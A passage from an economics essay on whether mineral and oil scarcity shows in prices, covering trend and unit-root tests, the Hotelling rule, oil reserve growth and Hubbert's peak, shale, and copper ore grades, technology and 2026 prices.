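The simplest way to look for a trend is to draw the straight line that best fits the logarithm of the price:

log price = *a* + *b* × year + deviation.

The slope *b* is the average growth rate, and researchers usually test whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. But a straight line cannot show a change of direction, and there is good reason to expect one. The price falls while better technology lowers costs faster than poorer ore raises them. It may rise later, when technology no longer offsets the decline in ore quality and the growth of the scarcity rent.

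Margaret Slade (1982), in *Trends in Natural-Resource Commodity Prices*, therefore added a squared term:

price = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *t*².

If *b* is negative and *c* positive, the curve is a U. With a starting price of 100, *b* = −1.2 and *c* = 0.01, the price falls to 64 after 60 years and returns to 100 after 120 years. Slade fitted curves like this to the major metals and fuels for 1870–1978 and found the U shape for almost all of them. Her results seemed to show that most minerals had already passed their lowest price. But her data ended just after the price rises of the 1970s, which pulled up the right-hand end of the curves. Most of these prices later fell.

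Other economists objected to the method itself. Fitting a line or a U assumes that prices return to it after every disturbance. They may instead follow a random walk, in which each year's price is last year's price plus an unpredictable change. The two cases differ by one number in the equation

this year's deviation = *φ* × last year's deviation + new shock.

If *φ* is 0.9, a shock that raises the price by 10% fades to about 3.5% after ten years. If *φ* is exactly 1, the full 10% remains permanently. Statisticians say such a series has a unit root.

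Over a century, a series with a unit root will usually end up well above or below where it began. A line fitted to it will then have a slope, and that slope will often be significant under the usual test even though no trend exists. This happens because the test counts each year as separate evidence, while in a random walk one large shock in 1915 is still present in every later year.

This matters a lot for Jacks's figure of 0.28% a year. Suppose his index typically moves up or down by 10% a year and every movement is permanent. The uncertainty about the average yearly change over 123 years is then 10 ÷ √123, or 0.9 percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce a measured rise or fall of 0.28% a year.

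Peter Berck and Michael Roberts (1996), in *Natural Resource Prices: Will They Ever Turn Up?*, found that prices like those Slade had studied did look like random walks, and that allowing for this left only a weak case for predicting a rise. Junsoo Lee, John List and Mark Strazicich (2006), in *Non-renewable Resource Prices: Deterministic or Stochastic Trends?*, reached the opposite conclusion by allowing for structural breaks, which are sudden changes in the level or slope of a trend. If the price of oil jumps in 1974 and stays high, a test that allows for only one unbroken line will treat the jump as a shock that never faded, and will indicate a unit root. When Lee and colleagues let each of 11 price series break twice between 1870 and 1990, they rejected the unit root for all of them.

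Their result supports the idea that prices have trends, but it is not much help in forecasting them. A trend that has broken twice in 120 years may break again, and the test finds breaks only after they have happened. Jacks tests whether the yearly changes in his index have a unit root, finds that they do not, and concludes that the index itself behaves like a random walk. But prices that always returned to a trend would give the same result, so his test cannot distinguish between the two.

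### Decades-long cycles

Long cycles make a trend even harder to see. Jacks uses a statistical filter to divide each price series into a trend of movements longer than 70 years, cycles of 20 to 70 years, and shorter movements. He finds complete cycles from 1903 to 1932 and from 1965 to 1996. A third began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was near its trough by 2023. He links the three cycles to the industrialisation of the United States, the rebuilding of Europe and Japan, and the growth of China. Simon and Ehrlich made their bet while the second cycle was declining from its peak.

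In Jacks's account, mines and oilfields cannot expand quickly enough when demand surges, so prices stay high for years. The high prices then fund exploration and new technology, and the added supply brings prices back to their trend or below it. Economists describe this process when they argue that scarcity corrects itself. We would expect price cycles if the process works, but the filter measures only their size and timing. It would find the same cycles if demand had fallen when each construction boom ended.

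The filter's estimates also rest on little data, since 115 years contain fewer than two 70-year movements. When Jacks left out the data after 2010, his estimate of the trend in 2010 was about 16% higher. Anyone estimating the trend at the top of the boom would have mistaken part of the boom for a permanent rise.

*150 Years of Boom and Bust* (Stuermer 2018) examines mineral prices and production since 1840. Demand shocks moved prices more than supply shocks did, and their effects lasted longer, for up to about 15 years. Over the whole period, prices were "basically trend-less", a phrase quoted by Our World in Data. Jacks's figures for the older industrial metals are similar. Copper's trend price fell by 29% between 1900 and 2015, or only about 0.3% a year. Oil is the major exception, and its price depended on regulators and cartels for much of the century.

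### The Hotelling rule against the record

Under the Hotelling rule, the scarcity rent of a mineral rises at the rate of interest. At a real interest rate of 3% a year, the rent would have multiplied by 38 between 1900 and 2023. If extraction had cost nothing, the price would have consisted entirely of rent and risen by the same factor. No commodity in Jacks's data rose nearly that much, and even oil's trend rose only a little more than fourfold.

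This refutes the simplest version of the rule, but a small enough rent would be hard to detect in almost any price. Suppose that in 1900 rent made up 1% of a mineral's price and a constant extraction cost made up the other 99%. By 2023 the price would have risen by 37%, which is close to what Jacks found for commodities as a whole. Rent would make up more than a quarter of the price, and the price would be rising faster each year. Yet for most of the century, the rise would have been too small to distinguish from a flat price.

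Testing the rule properly requires observing the rent, which owners do not publish. In *A Test of the Theory of Exhaustible Resources*, Robert Halvorsen and Tim Smith (1991) used the costs of Canadian metal mines to estimate how much an extra ton of ore in the ground was worth to the mining companies. Its value did not grow as the theory requires, and they strongly rejected the theory.

Merton Miller and Charles Upton (1985), in *A Test of the Hotelling Valuation Principle*, used stock market values instead. Under the rule, owners neither gain nor lose by waiting, so each barrel in the ground should be worth the current rent, no matter when they plan to sell it. Miller and Upton compared the market value of American oil and gas companies with the value of their reserves calculated this way, and the two agreed fairly well. When they repeated the test on later data, the fit was worse. Even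 a good fit would show only how investors priced reserves at the time, and their forecasts could still be wrong.

The basic model leaves out most of what happened to minerals in the twentieth century. Companies kept finding more, and each large discovery lowers the rent that owners can expect, so the price may drop to a new, lower path. Extraction costs also fell, as Barnett and Morse found, and falling costs can outweigh rising rent for decades. Suppose extraction costs $39 of a $40 price and gets 1% cheaper every year, while the remaining $1 of rent grows by 3% a year. The price falls for about 65 years and then rises, following Slade's U even though owners obey the rule throughout.

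Mines are also slow to build and expensive to close. A real owner who expects a lower rent next year cannot suddenly double this year's output, though the textbook owner can. An owner with debts or an uncertain title may sell at any price. The rule depends on owners forecasting well and adjusting quickly. In practice, according to Jacks, a surge in demand can keep prices away from their trend for decades.

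### What a flat price can show

According to Our World in Data, the world now produces about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. The real prices of both are in the same range as they were then. However much ore was depleted, supply kept up with demand without a lasting rise in real prices. This is better evidence for Simon's view than the wager was. Someone in 1900 who knew how much metal the next century would use, but expected no improvement in methods, would surely have predicted much higher prices.

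The flat long-run price is weaker evidence that high prices relieved scarcity. Averaged over the whole century, the price of copper gave people little more reason to economise than they had in 1900. Two explanations fit a flat price equally well. Prices may have risen repeatedly, each time prompting the search and invention that brought them back down, as in Jacks's cycles. Or technology may have improved independently of prices, as Barnett and Morse believed, and prevented most of the rise. Telling these apart requires evidence on whether people searched and invented more after prices rose.

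As Norgaard argued, a price can also stay flat while the stock shrinks, since owners may not know how little is left. The price also leaves out externalities, such as river pollution from mines. Growth in output makes past prices an uncertain guide to future costs. Copper output that rises fortyfold in 120 years doubles about every 23 years, and in each doubling period miners dig up roughly as much as in all the years before. If growth continues at that rate, the world will need about as much copper in the next 23 years as people have ever mined.

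## Oil reserves that grew while oil was used

The geologist M. King Hubbert (1956) reported in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* that the United States had 30.0 billion barrels of proved oil reserves, meaning oil that companies had located and could extract at a profit. The country had produced 2.42 billion barrels in 1955, and at that rate the reserves would have lasted about twelve years. Yet in 2025 the United States produced about 5 billion barrels, more than in any previous year, and still had proved reserves of roughly 46 billion barrels, equal to about nine years of output.

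Dividing today's oil reserves by today's annual use shows how large the reserves are relative to that use. People commit the fixed-stock fallacy when they read the result as the time left until oil runs out, because they assume that nobody will add to the reserves.

### The resource tables of *The Limits to Growth*

The forecast gets worse if use is growing. Let *s* be the number of years the reserves would last at constant use, and *r* the yearly growth of use. Adding up the growing yearly amounts until they equal the reserves gives

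years = ln(1 + *r* × *s*) ÷ *r*.

With a 40-year supply and growth of 3.5% a year, this is ln(2.4) ÷ 0.035, or 25 years.

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) applied this formula to 19 minerals and fuels, using reserve figures from the US Bureau of Mines, and then repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves. Some of the results follow, in years from about 1970.

| Resource | Constant use | Growth of use per year | Growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves |
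|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Tin | 17 | 1.1% | 15 | 61 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 6.4% | 31 | 55 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |
| Coal | 2,300 | 4.1% | 111 | 150 |

The last column contains the book's best argument. Five times as much oil would last only 30 years longer, because by the fiftieth year people would be using seven times as much as at the start. Anyone who answers a depletion forecast by saying there is more in the ground also has to estimate how much more there is and how fast use will grow.

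A French defence of *The Limits to Growth* objects that the book never predicted that oil would be gone by 2000, and that the table only recorded what people knew at the time. The objection is fair, and the book also had a more detailed model that accounted for prices. In that model, chromium stays cheap while technology keeps up with poorer ore, then becomes expensive, and users economise and switch to other metals. Mining ends after 125 years, or 145 if the reserves are twice as large. But Meadows and colleagues predicted that most of the important minerals and fuels would be "extremely costly" within a century if use kept growing exponentially, however much more people found.

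Oil reserves grew, and oil use rose more slowly than the book assumed. At the end of 1970 the world had about 612 billion barrels of proved reserves, according to the economist M. A. Adelman in the American policy magazine Regulation (2004). It produced 767 billion barrels over the next 33 years and still had about 1,028 billion left, because almost 1,200 billion had been added to reserves. At the book's rate of growth, the world would have used about 990 billion barrels, so slower growth, partly due to energy-saving invention after 1973, saved more than 200 billion.

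The world now has about 1.7 trillion barrels of proved oil reserves and uses about 38 billion barrels a year, so reserves would last about 45 years at the current rate. In 1970, the equivalent figure was 31 years. The first estimate of world reserves, made in 1944, was 51 billion barrels, according to Econlib's *Resourceship*. That much oil would last about sixteen months at today's rate.

### How oil becomes a reserve

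In 1972, Vincent McKelvey, the director of the US Geological Survey (USGS), published the standard way of classifying minerals. The Bureau of Land Management's *Classification of Mineral Reserves and Resources* recommended it to people working with minerals. McKelvey's system is a box with two scales. Geologists are more certain about the existence and size of deposits further to the left, and deposits nearer the top are more profitable to extract. Reserves are only the top left corner, and the rest of the box is resources that are too uncertain, too expensive to extract, or both.

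The official version is in the U.S. Bureau of Mines and U.S. Geological Survey's *Principles of a Resource/Reserve Classification for Minerals* (1980). It defines reserves as what a company could extract economically "at the time of determination", so every estimate must have a date and an author. It has a separate space for past production, since oil already burned is no longer a resource.

Oil can enter the reserves corner in several ways. Drilling moves oil leftwards. A company with two productive wells a few miles apart can only infer that there is oil between them, but a third well can confirm it. Better recovery moves oil upwards. Hubbert estimated that the methods of 1956 got only about a third of the oil out of the ground. Raising that share from 33% to 40% would increase a field's recoverable oil by about a fifth without any new discovery.

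A higher price also adds to reserves, though less than one might expect in fields that already have wells. Suppose a well starts at 100 barrels a day, declines by a constant percentage each year, and costs $1,000 a day to run. At $40 a barrel, the owner shuts it when output falls to 25 barrels a day. At $80, the owner keeps it open until output falls to 12.5 barrels a day. Doubling the price increases the well's lifetime output by only about 17%. Higher prices add more oil by making new wells worth drilling.

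A company that reports only the oil around its existing wells will also report more each year as it drills, even if its geologists never change their estimate of the whole field. *The Reality of Reserve Growth* (Verma, 2022) lists price, operating conditions, government policy and technology among the influences on reserve growth, which is the increase in estimates for deposits already discovered.

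In *Fixed View Of Resource Limits Creates Undue Pessimism*, Adelman and Lynch (1997) report that BP estimated its Forties field in the North Sea at 1.8 billion barrels in 1970. By 1995 the "Forties system" had produced 3.6 billion barrels and had another 2.8 billion in reserve. Part of the increase came from nearby fields that became worth developing once pipelines and platforms were in place, so the increase overstates the error in the original estimate.

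The USGS's 2000 assessment was the first to forecast reserve growth for the whole world, according to Ahlbrandt's *USGS assessment shows 20% climb in oil reserves* (2001). The USGS's *Global Significance of Reserve Growth* (2005) gives the forecast as 600 billion barrels over 30 years. The USGS later compared the forecast with what happened from 1996 to 2003, which was 27% of the period. About 28% of the expected reserve growth had taken place, or roughly 170 billion barrels, but only 11% of the expected new discoveries.

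This fits *Future petroleum supply* (Klett, 2005), which found that reserve growth was adding at least as much oil as new fields. The slow discoveries are a warning, since companies cannot keep improving old fields forever without finding new ones. But more recent estimates of reserve growth are still large. *U.S. Geological Survey assessment of reserve growth outside of the United States* (USGS, 2015) projects another 665 billion barrels, and *Assessment of potential additions to conventional oil and gas resources* (USGS, 2012) adds 32 billion for American fields outside federal waters. Together, that is about 18 years of world oil use at the present rate.

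### Adelman's inventory

Adelman wrote in *Mineral Depletion, with Special Reference to Petroleum* that "there is no fixed stock, only a flow into current inventory" (Adelman 1990). On this view, proved reserves are like the goods in a shop's storeroom. A shop with two weeks' supply of milk has ordered as much as it expects to sell before the next delivery, so the small supply doesn't mean that milk is about to run out.

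An oil company has good reason to keep its inventory of proven oil small, because it pays for drilling long before it sells the oil. Suppose it costs $5 to prove a barrel that the company will sell in 30 years. At 8% interest, that $5 would grow to about $50 by then, so the company does better to wait before proving the barrel. This is why American reserves could equal about a decade of output both in 1956 and 70 years later. Producers outside the OPEC cartel had reserves of about 200 billion barrels at the end of 1970, produced 460 billion over the next 33 years, and still had 209 billion.

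Adelman and Lynch described the oil industry as a "tug-of-war between depletion and knowledge". Knowledge sometimes outpaced depletion even when prices were falling. The real price of oil fell by about 75% in the fifteen or so years before they wrote, yet output outside OPEC grew. High prices in the 1970s probably paid for some of the exploration and technology behind that growth, so it may partly have been a delayed response to price. But if depletion had been making oil much more expensive to produce, such a large fall in price should have reduced supply.

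Adelman also looked for signs that new reserves were becoming more expensive, which would have led companies to pay more for oilfields that others had already developed. He and Campbell Watkins examined sales of American reserves from 1982 to 2002 and found no increase in the price per barrel in the ground. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because oil was very expensive in 1982 and its real price fell by about two thirds between 1980 and 1986. Oilfields are worth less when oil is cheap, so falling oil prices could have hidden a rise in the cost of finding more. Adelman's earlier evidence, that development costs worldwide had been stable since 1955, is more direct.

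The cartel makes it hard to use oil prices as a measure of scarcity. Adelman reports that the real price rose by about 1,300% between 1970 and 1980, and that Saudi Arabia had over 80 known fields and used only nine. Other countries were therefore developing expensive oil in deep water while much of the world's cheapest oil stayed in the ground, whereas Ricardo assumed that the cheapest would be used first. But the high price gave companies the same reason to drill in the North Sea whether a cartel or depletion had caused it.

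### Hubbert's curve

Hubbert, who worked for Shell, asked when output would peak. His method starts from two facts about a resource that cannot renew itself. Output is zero before anyone extracts it and zero again after the last barrel, and the area under a graph of yearly output equals the total amount that people ever extract:

total = sum of output over all years.

Given an estimate of the total oil that will ever be produced, one can plot output so far and extend the curve so that the area under it equals that total.

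Hubbert first assumed that the United States would produce a total of 150 billion barrels, so the area under his production curve had to equal that amount. Americans had already used slightly more than 50 billion. Output was still rising and would take decades to decline as old wells slowly emptied, so almost any curve he could draw peaked at about 1965. When he added 50 billion barrels to the total, as much as eight fields the size of East Texas, the peak moved only to about 1970.

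American output did peak in 1970. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* gives that year's output as 3.5 billion barrels, while Hubbert had expected 3 billion. *On The Portents of Peak Oil*, by the economist James Smith (2010), gives 4.1 billion and calls the forecast much too low. His figure comes from BP's statistics, which also count liquids from natural gas. Hubbert left those out, so 3.5 billion is the fairer comparison.

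The forecast was a considerable achievement. The USGS under McKelvey disputed Hubbert's view of American oil for years, as *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* recounts. Adelman and Lynch suggest that output may have peaked because imported oil was cheaper. Cheaper imports can't be the whole explanation, because oil became far more expensive during the 1970s, yet American output did not return to its 1970 level for almost half a century. Price controls on American oil weakened the incentive to produce more, but only until the government ended them in 1981.

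Hubbert's other forecasts were less accurate. He expected American natural gas production to peak at 14 trillion cubic feet a year, but Smith reports 21 trillion in 2009. He expected world oil output to peak in about 2000, but it was still growing in 2014, when it passed 30 billion barrels, according to Science News' *The Oracle of Oil*. Even American oil output declined much more slowly than he expected. In 1996 it was about twice his forecast, partly because he had not counted Alaska.

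The total is the weak part of the method, because it depends on future prices and technology. Forecasters cannot work it out from past output. Smith cites a test in which curves with totals from 150 to 600 billion barrels fitted past American output almost equally well.

Smith also shows that a peak in output is a poor guide to how much oil is left. He took a simple Hotelling model with a fixed stock, an extraction cost of $20 and a substitute at $100. Output peaks at the very beginning if demand grows by 0.5% a year, after people have used 36% of the stock if it grows by 1.5%, and when nothing remains if it grows by 2.75%. An early peak may therefore be a sign of weak demand, which gives little reason to expect a shortage.

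One of Hubbert's own graphs shows how new search methods can revive oil output, an effect he underestimated. Output in Illinois rose after 1905, when companies searched by studying rocks at the surface, and then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 companies began using seismographs to search under the thick glacial soil, and by 1940 output had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert knew the reason and even allowed for a third cycle in Illinois, but he drew a single peak for the country as a whole.

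### Shale

The second American peak came from shale. Some shale and similar rock contains oil in pores so small that it barely flows. To extract it, companies drill down to the layer, turn the drill sideways and continue through the rock for a mile or more. They then pump in water and sand at high pressure, which opens cracks and holds them open. Geologists had known about much of this oil for decades, but almost none of it counted as reserves. It is different from the "oil shale" that Hubbert listed separately, at 1,000 billion barrels for the United States. Oil shale contains no liquid oil, so producers have to heat the rock to make some, and hardly anyone does because it is too expensive.

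American crude output fell from 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 5 million in 2008, then passed the old record in 2018 and reached about 13.6 million in 2025. High prices were one cause of this recovery, but the fracturing method it relied on had been developed earlier, for natural gas. After the gas shortages of the 1970s, the federal government paid for test wells in eastern shale, and from 1980 it gave a tax credit for gas from rock where extraction was difficult. Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, worked on the shale near Fort Worth from 1981 and found a cheap way to fracture it in the late 1990s, when oil and gas were both cheap. Much of the invention therefore came from public funding and one company's persistence, without high prices to encourage it.

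Price mattered more once the method existed. Drillers began using it for oil on a large scale as the price rose towards $100 a barrel, and output grew fastest while the price stayed near that level. When the price fell by more than half after 2014, American output dropped by only about 6% in the worst year, because companies had learned to drill each well more cheaply. This is what one would expect if high prices pay for learning and the lower costs remain afterwards.

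Leases affected where and how fast companies drilled. American landowners often own the oil under their land and can lease it to a driller, whereas in most countries it belongs to the state. A typical lease lapses after three to five years unless the company has a producing well, so companies had to drill quickly even when waiting for a better price would have earned them more. Argentina and China have shale of similar quality, and the difference in ownership is one reason the shale boom was mostly American.

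Cheap credit also sped up the boom. Short-term interest rates were near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, and many shale companies borrowed to drill and spent more than they earned. After the oil price fell, more than 200 North American producers went bankrupt, so for some years lenders and shareholders were paying part of the cost of American oil. But American output set new records in 2023, when interest rates were above 5% and investors were demanding dividends, so cheap credit cannot have been essential by then. It seems likely that research made shale possible, price made it worthwhile, and leases and credit mainly made it happen sooner. Nobody can say precisely how much oil each of the four causes added, because each depended on the others.

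Hubbert's defenders can correctly say that he was forecasting oil from ordinary wells, and that American output from those wells peaked in 1970. But this means his forecast applied only to the methods of his time. Adelman and Lynch did not list fractured shale among the promising new sources of oil in 1997 either, but they claimed that nobody can know the limit, and the shale boom was consistent with that.

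### Objections from geology

Geologists reply that the oil in the earth's crust is finite. Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, argue that the limit is too distant to matter. They compare the organic carbon in the crust with the yearly use of oil, gas and coal, and calculate a supply of about 1.3 million years. Most of that carbon is thinly scattered through rock and nobody has a way to use it as fuel, so the figure offers little reassurance. Schwerhoff and Stuermer accept that conventional oil may run out someday, but they expect other fossil fuels to replace it.

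Even if the supply would last 1.3 million years at a constant rate of use, by the formula above it would last only about 300 years if use grew by 3.5% a year. The geologists are therefore right that growth in the use of any fuel must stop eventually. But this does not establish when growth in oil use will stop, or whether it will stop because oil becomes expensive or because people prefer something else. The damage from burning oil may well limit its use more tightly than the amount in the ground does.

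Politics also influences some reported reserves. OPEC sets production quotas, and Adelman and Lynch suspected some members of exaggerating their reserves to get larger quotas. OPEC's proved reserves rose from 412 billion barrels in 1970 to 819 billion 33 years later, even though its members had produced 307 billion in the meantime. The implied additions of 714 billion barrels were about 60% of the world's total additions, and Adelman called the figures shaky, so world totals deserve little trust. Yet some of the growth must be real. At their average rate of production over those years, OPEC's members would have used up the original 412 billion barrels by about 2015, and they are still among the largest exporters. Producers elsewhere, who had no quotas to raise, also replaced everything they extracted.

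The last objection is that extraction takes energy. If a field yields 20 units of energy for each unit used in drilling and pumping, extraction uses 5% of its output. At a ratio of 5, the share is 20%, and at 2 it is half. A barrel from a low-ratio deposit adds much less net energy than a barrel from an easy field, although both count the same in the reserves. Oil sands, which make up most of Canada's reserves, are a good example because producers use heat to separate the heavy oil from them.

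The price does reflect much of this extra energy, because companies have to buy their fuel. They will leave a field that needs more energy alone if the price of oil is too low to cover the added expense. The objection becomes decisive when extraction takes as much energy as the oil contains. Such a deposit can't be a source of energy at any price, though a company might still exploit it to turn cheap gas or electricity into liquid fuel. Well before that point, reserves measured in barrels can grow faster than the energy they will provide.

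## Copper from ever poorer ore

Copper miners have also moved to deposits that take more work per tonne of copper. In the 1770s, miners in Cornwall dug ore that averaged about 12% copper by weight, according to figures by the mineral economist Phillip Crowson in Arizona Geology (2012). By 1900 Michigan's ore averaged 2.6%. The mining consultancy AME calculates that the world average fell from 0.75% in 2005 to 0.56% in 2023. If only depletion affected the price, copper would now cost several times as much as it did in 1900.

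| Year | Average ore grade | World mine output (million tonnes) | Price per tonne in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 2.6% (Michigan) | 0.5 | $13,800 |
| 1930 | 1.7% | 1.6 | $5,600 |
| 1970 | 1.3% | 5.9 | $10,600 |
| 2000 | 0.85% | 13.2 | $3,600 |
| 2025 | 0.56% (2023) | 23 | $10,800 |

The early figures for ore grade are rough because many companies kept theirs secret. In *Copper*, a US Geological Survey summary, Flanagan (2026) puts output in 2025 at 23 million tonnes, about 46 times the 1900 figure. The real price swung widely over those years. In 2025 dollars, it was about $18,500 a tonne in 1916, during the First World War, and about $3,000 in both 1932 and 2002.

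Bamber (2019), in *Co-Dependencies in Copper*, writes that the price of copper has risen dramatically because of the cost of processing so much poor ore. The price did rise about thirtyfold in nominal dollars between 1900 and 2025, but American consumer prices rose even more.

### How miners made poor ore pay

Suppose a mill recovers 90% of the copper in its ore and a smelter recovers 97% of what the mill sends it. A tonne of copper then takes 57 tonnes of ore at a grade of 2%, and 229 tonnes at 0.5%. Miners also have to remove waste rock, which S&P Global put at 1.62 tonnes for each tonne of copper ore in 2022. That brings the total to 150 tonnes of rock at 2% and 600 tonnes at 0.5%. For the metal to cost the same at the lower grade, miners have to handle each tonne of rock for a quarter of the cost.

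Open-pit mining did much to make poorer ore worth mining. Underground miners usually look for rich ore, because each tonne is expensive to bring up. But much of the world's copper is in specks scattered through enormous bodies of rock. In 1906 a company began digging one of these bodies with steam shovels at Bingham Canyon in Utah. Its ore was about 2% copper, too poor for ordinary underground mining to be profitable. Later pits worked ore well below 1%. About half the world's copper ore came from open pits in the 1930s and about 90% by the 1970s. Over the same period, the energy needed to mine a tonne of ore fell by almost 60%, partly because power stations became more efficient. Larger machines also saved labour, and one driver can now move more than 300 tonnes at a time.

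Froth flotation, which American copper mills adopted in the 1910s, got more metal out of the same rock. Older mills washed crushed ore so that the heavy copper minerals sank, but the water carried the finest grains away with the waste. In flotation, the mill grinds the ore to powder and mixes it with water and chemicals that make the copper minerals stick to air bubbles. Workers then skim off the froth, which dries to a concentrate of about 30% copper. If an old mill recovered 65% of the copper and flotation recovers 90%, the cost of mining enough ore for a tonne of metal falls by 28%. The smelter has to melt only about 3.4 tonnes of concentrate for each tonne of copper, even if the mine dug 229 tonnes of ore. Flotation thus made it possible to use fine-grained sulphide ores containing 1% copper or less.

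Flotation works badly on oxide ores, so miners treat them with acid instead. They sprinkle dilute sulphuric acid over a heap of crushed ore and collect the copper solution that runs out. Until the 1960s, many producers recovered the copper by adding about two tonnes of scrap iron per tonne of copper, and then had to smelt the impure result. Solvent extraction and electrowinning replaced this method. An organic liquid takes the copper out of the weak solution and releases it into a strong one, from which an electric current deposits nearly pure metal. The first commercial plant opened in Arizona in 1968.

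This method avoids the cost of fine grinding and smelting, so it can be profitable on oxide ore and old waste heaps with well under 0.5% copper. But it recovers only about 70% of the metal, and it uses a lot of acid and about 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne of copper. The conflict between the United States and Iran restricted acid supplies in 2026. By November about 10% of the copper made this way was losing money at a price of $13,000 a tonne, according to a cost estimate in finanzen.at's *Copper price erases Nvidia rebound as investors steer clear of metals* (2026).

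High prices were only part of the reason for these improvements. The Utah pit opened when copper was expensive, but American mines cut costs hardest in the 1980s, when copper was cheap and many people expected the industry to collapse. Between 1985 and 1998, American output of refined copper from ore doubled, although the real price was 23% lower in 1998 than in 1985. A few years of high prices in between helped pay for the investment. Clean-air laws also helped, because they made smelters capture their sulphur dioxide and turn it into sulphuric acid, which leaching needed. Mine owners gain from cutting costs whether copper is expensive or cheap, so they had a reason to improve their methods even without a shortage.

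### The Stuermer–Schwerhoff model

Schwerhoff and Stuermer explain how the cost of a metal can stay flat while its ore gets steadily poorer. Their model combines a rule about geology with a rule about technology.

The geological rule is that poorer rock contains more metal in total, because there is so much more of it. At any grade *O*, the quantity of metal is *δ* ÷ *O*, where *δ* is larger for more abundant metals. Adding up all the metal from pure deposits down to the poorest grade that companies can work gives

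metal made available = −*δ* × ln(*O*).

Under this formula, every halving of the workable grade adds the same amount of metal, so going from 2% to 1% adds as much as going from 1% to 0.5%.

The technological rule is that progress has diminishing returns. If *N* is the level of technology and *μ* measures how effective it is, the poorest workable grade is

*O* = *e*^(−*μN*).

Each equal step in technology therefore lowers the workable grade by the same percentage, which means fewer and fewer percentage points. Putting the two formulas together gives

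metal made available = *δ* × *μ* × *N*.

The diminishing returns have cancelled out. Suppose one step in technology costs $10 billion, halves the workable grade and makes 100 million tonnes of copper available. The next step costs another $10 billion and again adds 100 million tonnes, so invention costs $100 a tonne both times. The price is the cost of extraction plus this cost of invention, and it stays level. If demand doubles, companies buy twice as much new technology. Growing sales pay for the invention, so the price does not have to rise first. This fits copper's history better than the view that people invent only after prices rise.

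Schwerhoff and Stuermer chose their formulas to match flat prices and growing output, so a flat copper price is not an independent test of their model. They have better evidence for the geological rule, including a study of copper deposits over the past 200 years. The model's weakest assumption is that extracting a tonne of metal costs the same in every deposit once the right technology exists. Even with that technology, producing a tonne of copper from 0.5% ore means moving four times as much rock as producing it from 2% ore.

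Energy use provides a separate check on the model. Producing a tonne of copper took about 70 gigajoules in the 1930s, 53 in the 1970s and 69 in the 2010s. Over the same decades, the average ore grade fell from 1.7% to 1.3% and then to 0.7%. Over the whole period, better technology fully offset the poorer ore, which supports the model. Since the 1970s, technology has not kept up because pits have become deeper and grades have fallen faster, even though new smelters use about 40% less energy. Much of the earlier saving also came from a one-time move to open pits.

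The geological rule may also fail at very low grades. Some geologists think there is a "mineralogical barrier", a grade below which copper no longer forms its own mineral grains and is instead scattered as atoms inside ordinary rock. Flotation would have no grains to collect, so companies would have to break the rock down chemically. Schwerhoff and Stuermer acknowledge that the evidence is unsettled. They calculate that the earth's crust contains enough copper for 76 million years at the current rate of extraction, but most of it would be below such a barrier.

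Flanagan gives more useful figures. Known deposits contain about 1.5 billion tonnes of copper, of which 980 million count as reserves, and geologists expect to find another 3.5 billion. The total equals about 220 years of output at the 2025 rate, or about 84 years if output grows by 2% a year.

### Substitutes and scrap

Users have replaced copper with aluminium in power cables and car radiators, with plastic in water pipes and drains, and with optical fibre in telephone networks. Aluminium conducts electricity less well, so a wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current with the same loss, but it still weighs only half as much because aluminium is so light. On 3 December 2026 copper cost $12,567 a tonne and aluminium $2,816, according to *Kupferpreis*, a German market report, so the metal in the aluminium wire costs about a ninth as much as the metal in the copper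 one. Copper remains in use where space is tight, as in motors, and where aluminium's less reliable joints would be a problem.

Price explains the switch to aluminium better than the switch to optical fibre. A fibre carries far more data than a copper wire, so telephone companies would have wanted it even if copper had been cheap. Fibre eased demand for copper, as petroleum did for British coal, but neither substitute was a response to scarcity.

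Recycling helps less than the usual figures suggest. Flanagan reports that scrap provided about 30% of American copper supply in 2025, but most of it was offcuts from copper that manufacturers had just bought. Scrap from discarded products came to 160,000 tonnes, or about 7% of consumption. In 1980 it was 613,000 tonnes, even though the real price was lower. The comparison exaggerates the decline in recycling, because Americans now export much of their scrap to be recycled abroad.

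Even perfect recycling could not supply a growing market. If copper stays in buildings and machines for 35 years, the scrap available in 2025 comes from metal mined in about 1990. The world's mines produced 9.2 million tonnes in 1990, 40% of what they produce now.

### The record prices of 2026

The London copper price averaged about $9,700 a tonne in 2025. It hit a record $14,858 on 9 September 2026, according to Investing News Network's *Copper Price Update* (2026), and had fallen to $12,175 by the end of November. In October the World Bank forecast averages of $13,200 for 2026 and $13,000 for 2027, according to finanzen.at's *World Bank lifts copper price outlook by 18%* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, even the forecast 2026 average would be slightly below the price in 1900.

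The World Bank pointed to demand from power grids and data centres, and to the slow development of new mines. The trading company Trafigura estimated that data centres would use almost 1 million tonnes in 2026, according to S&P Global's *Tight copper supply, AI demand dominate LME Week dialogue* (2026). That is about 3.5% of world consumption, and Trafigura expected other demand to fall. World demand fell slightly in the first half of the year, so a surge in consumption cannot explain the record. Accidents in 2025 had reduced output at two of the largest mines, Grasberg in Indonesia and Kamoa-Kakula in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Traders were also shipping copper to the United States ahead of a possible import tariff, which left less for other countries.

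The International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, expected a refined copper surplus of 104,000 tonnes in 2026 and 368,000 in 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027* (2026). But the research firm BloombergNEF expected mine supply to fall short of demand from 2028. It forecast a shortfall of 3 million tonnes in 2035 and 20 million, or 44% of demand, in 2050, according to the same journal's *Copper surplus masks looming $332B mine shortfall* (2026).

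The forecast shortfall of 44% is better read as an estimate of how much has to change, because the price would rise until supply and demand matched. Even short-term forecasts are not very reliable. In October 2025 the Study Group predicted a deficit of 150,000 tonnes for 2026, and six months later it predicted a surplus, as NDTV Profit's *ICSG Sees Global Copper Demand At 28.7 Million Tonnes in 2026* (2026) reports.

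### Is this time different?

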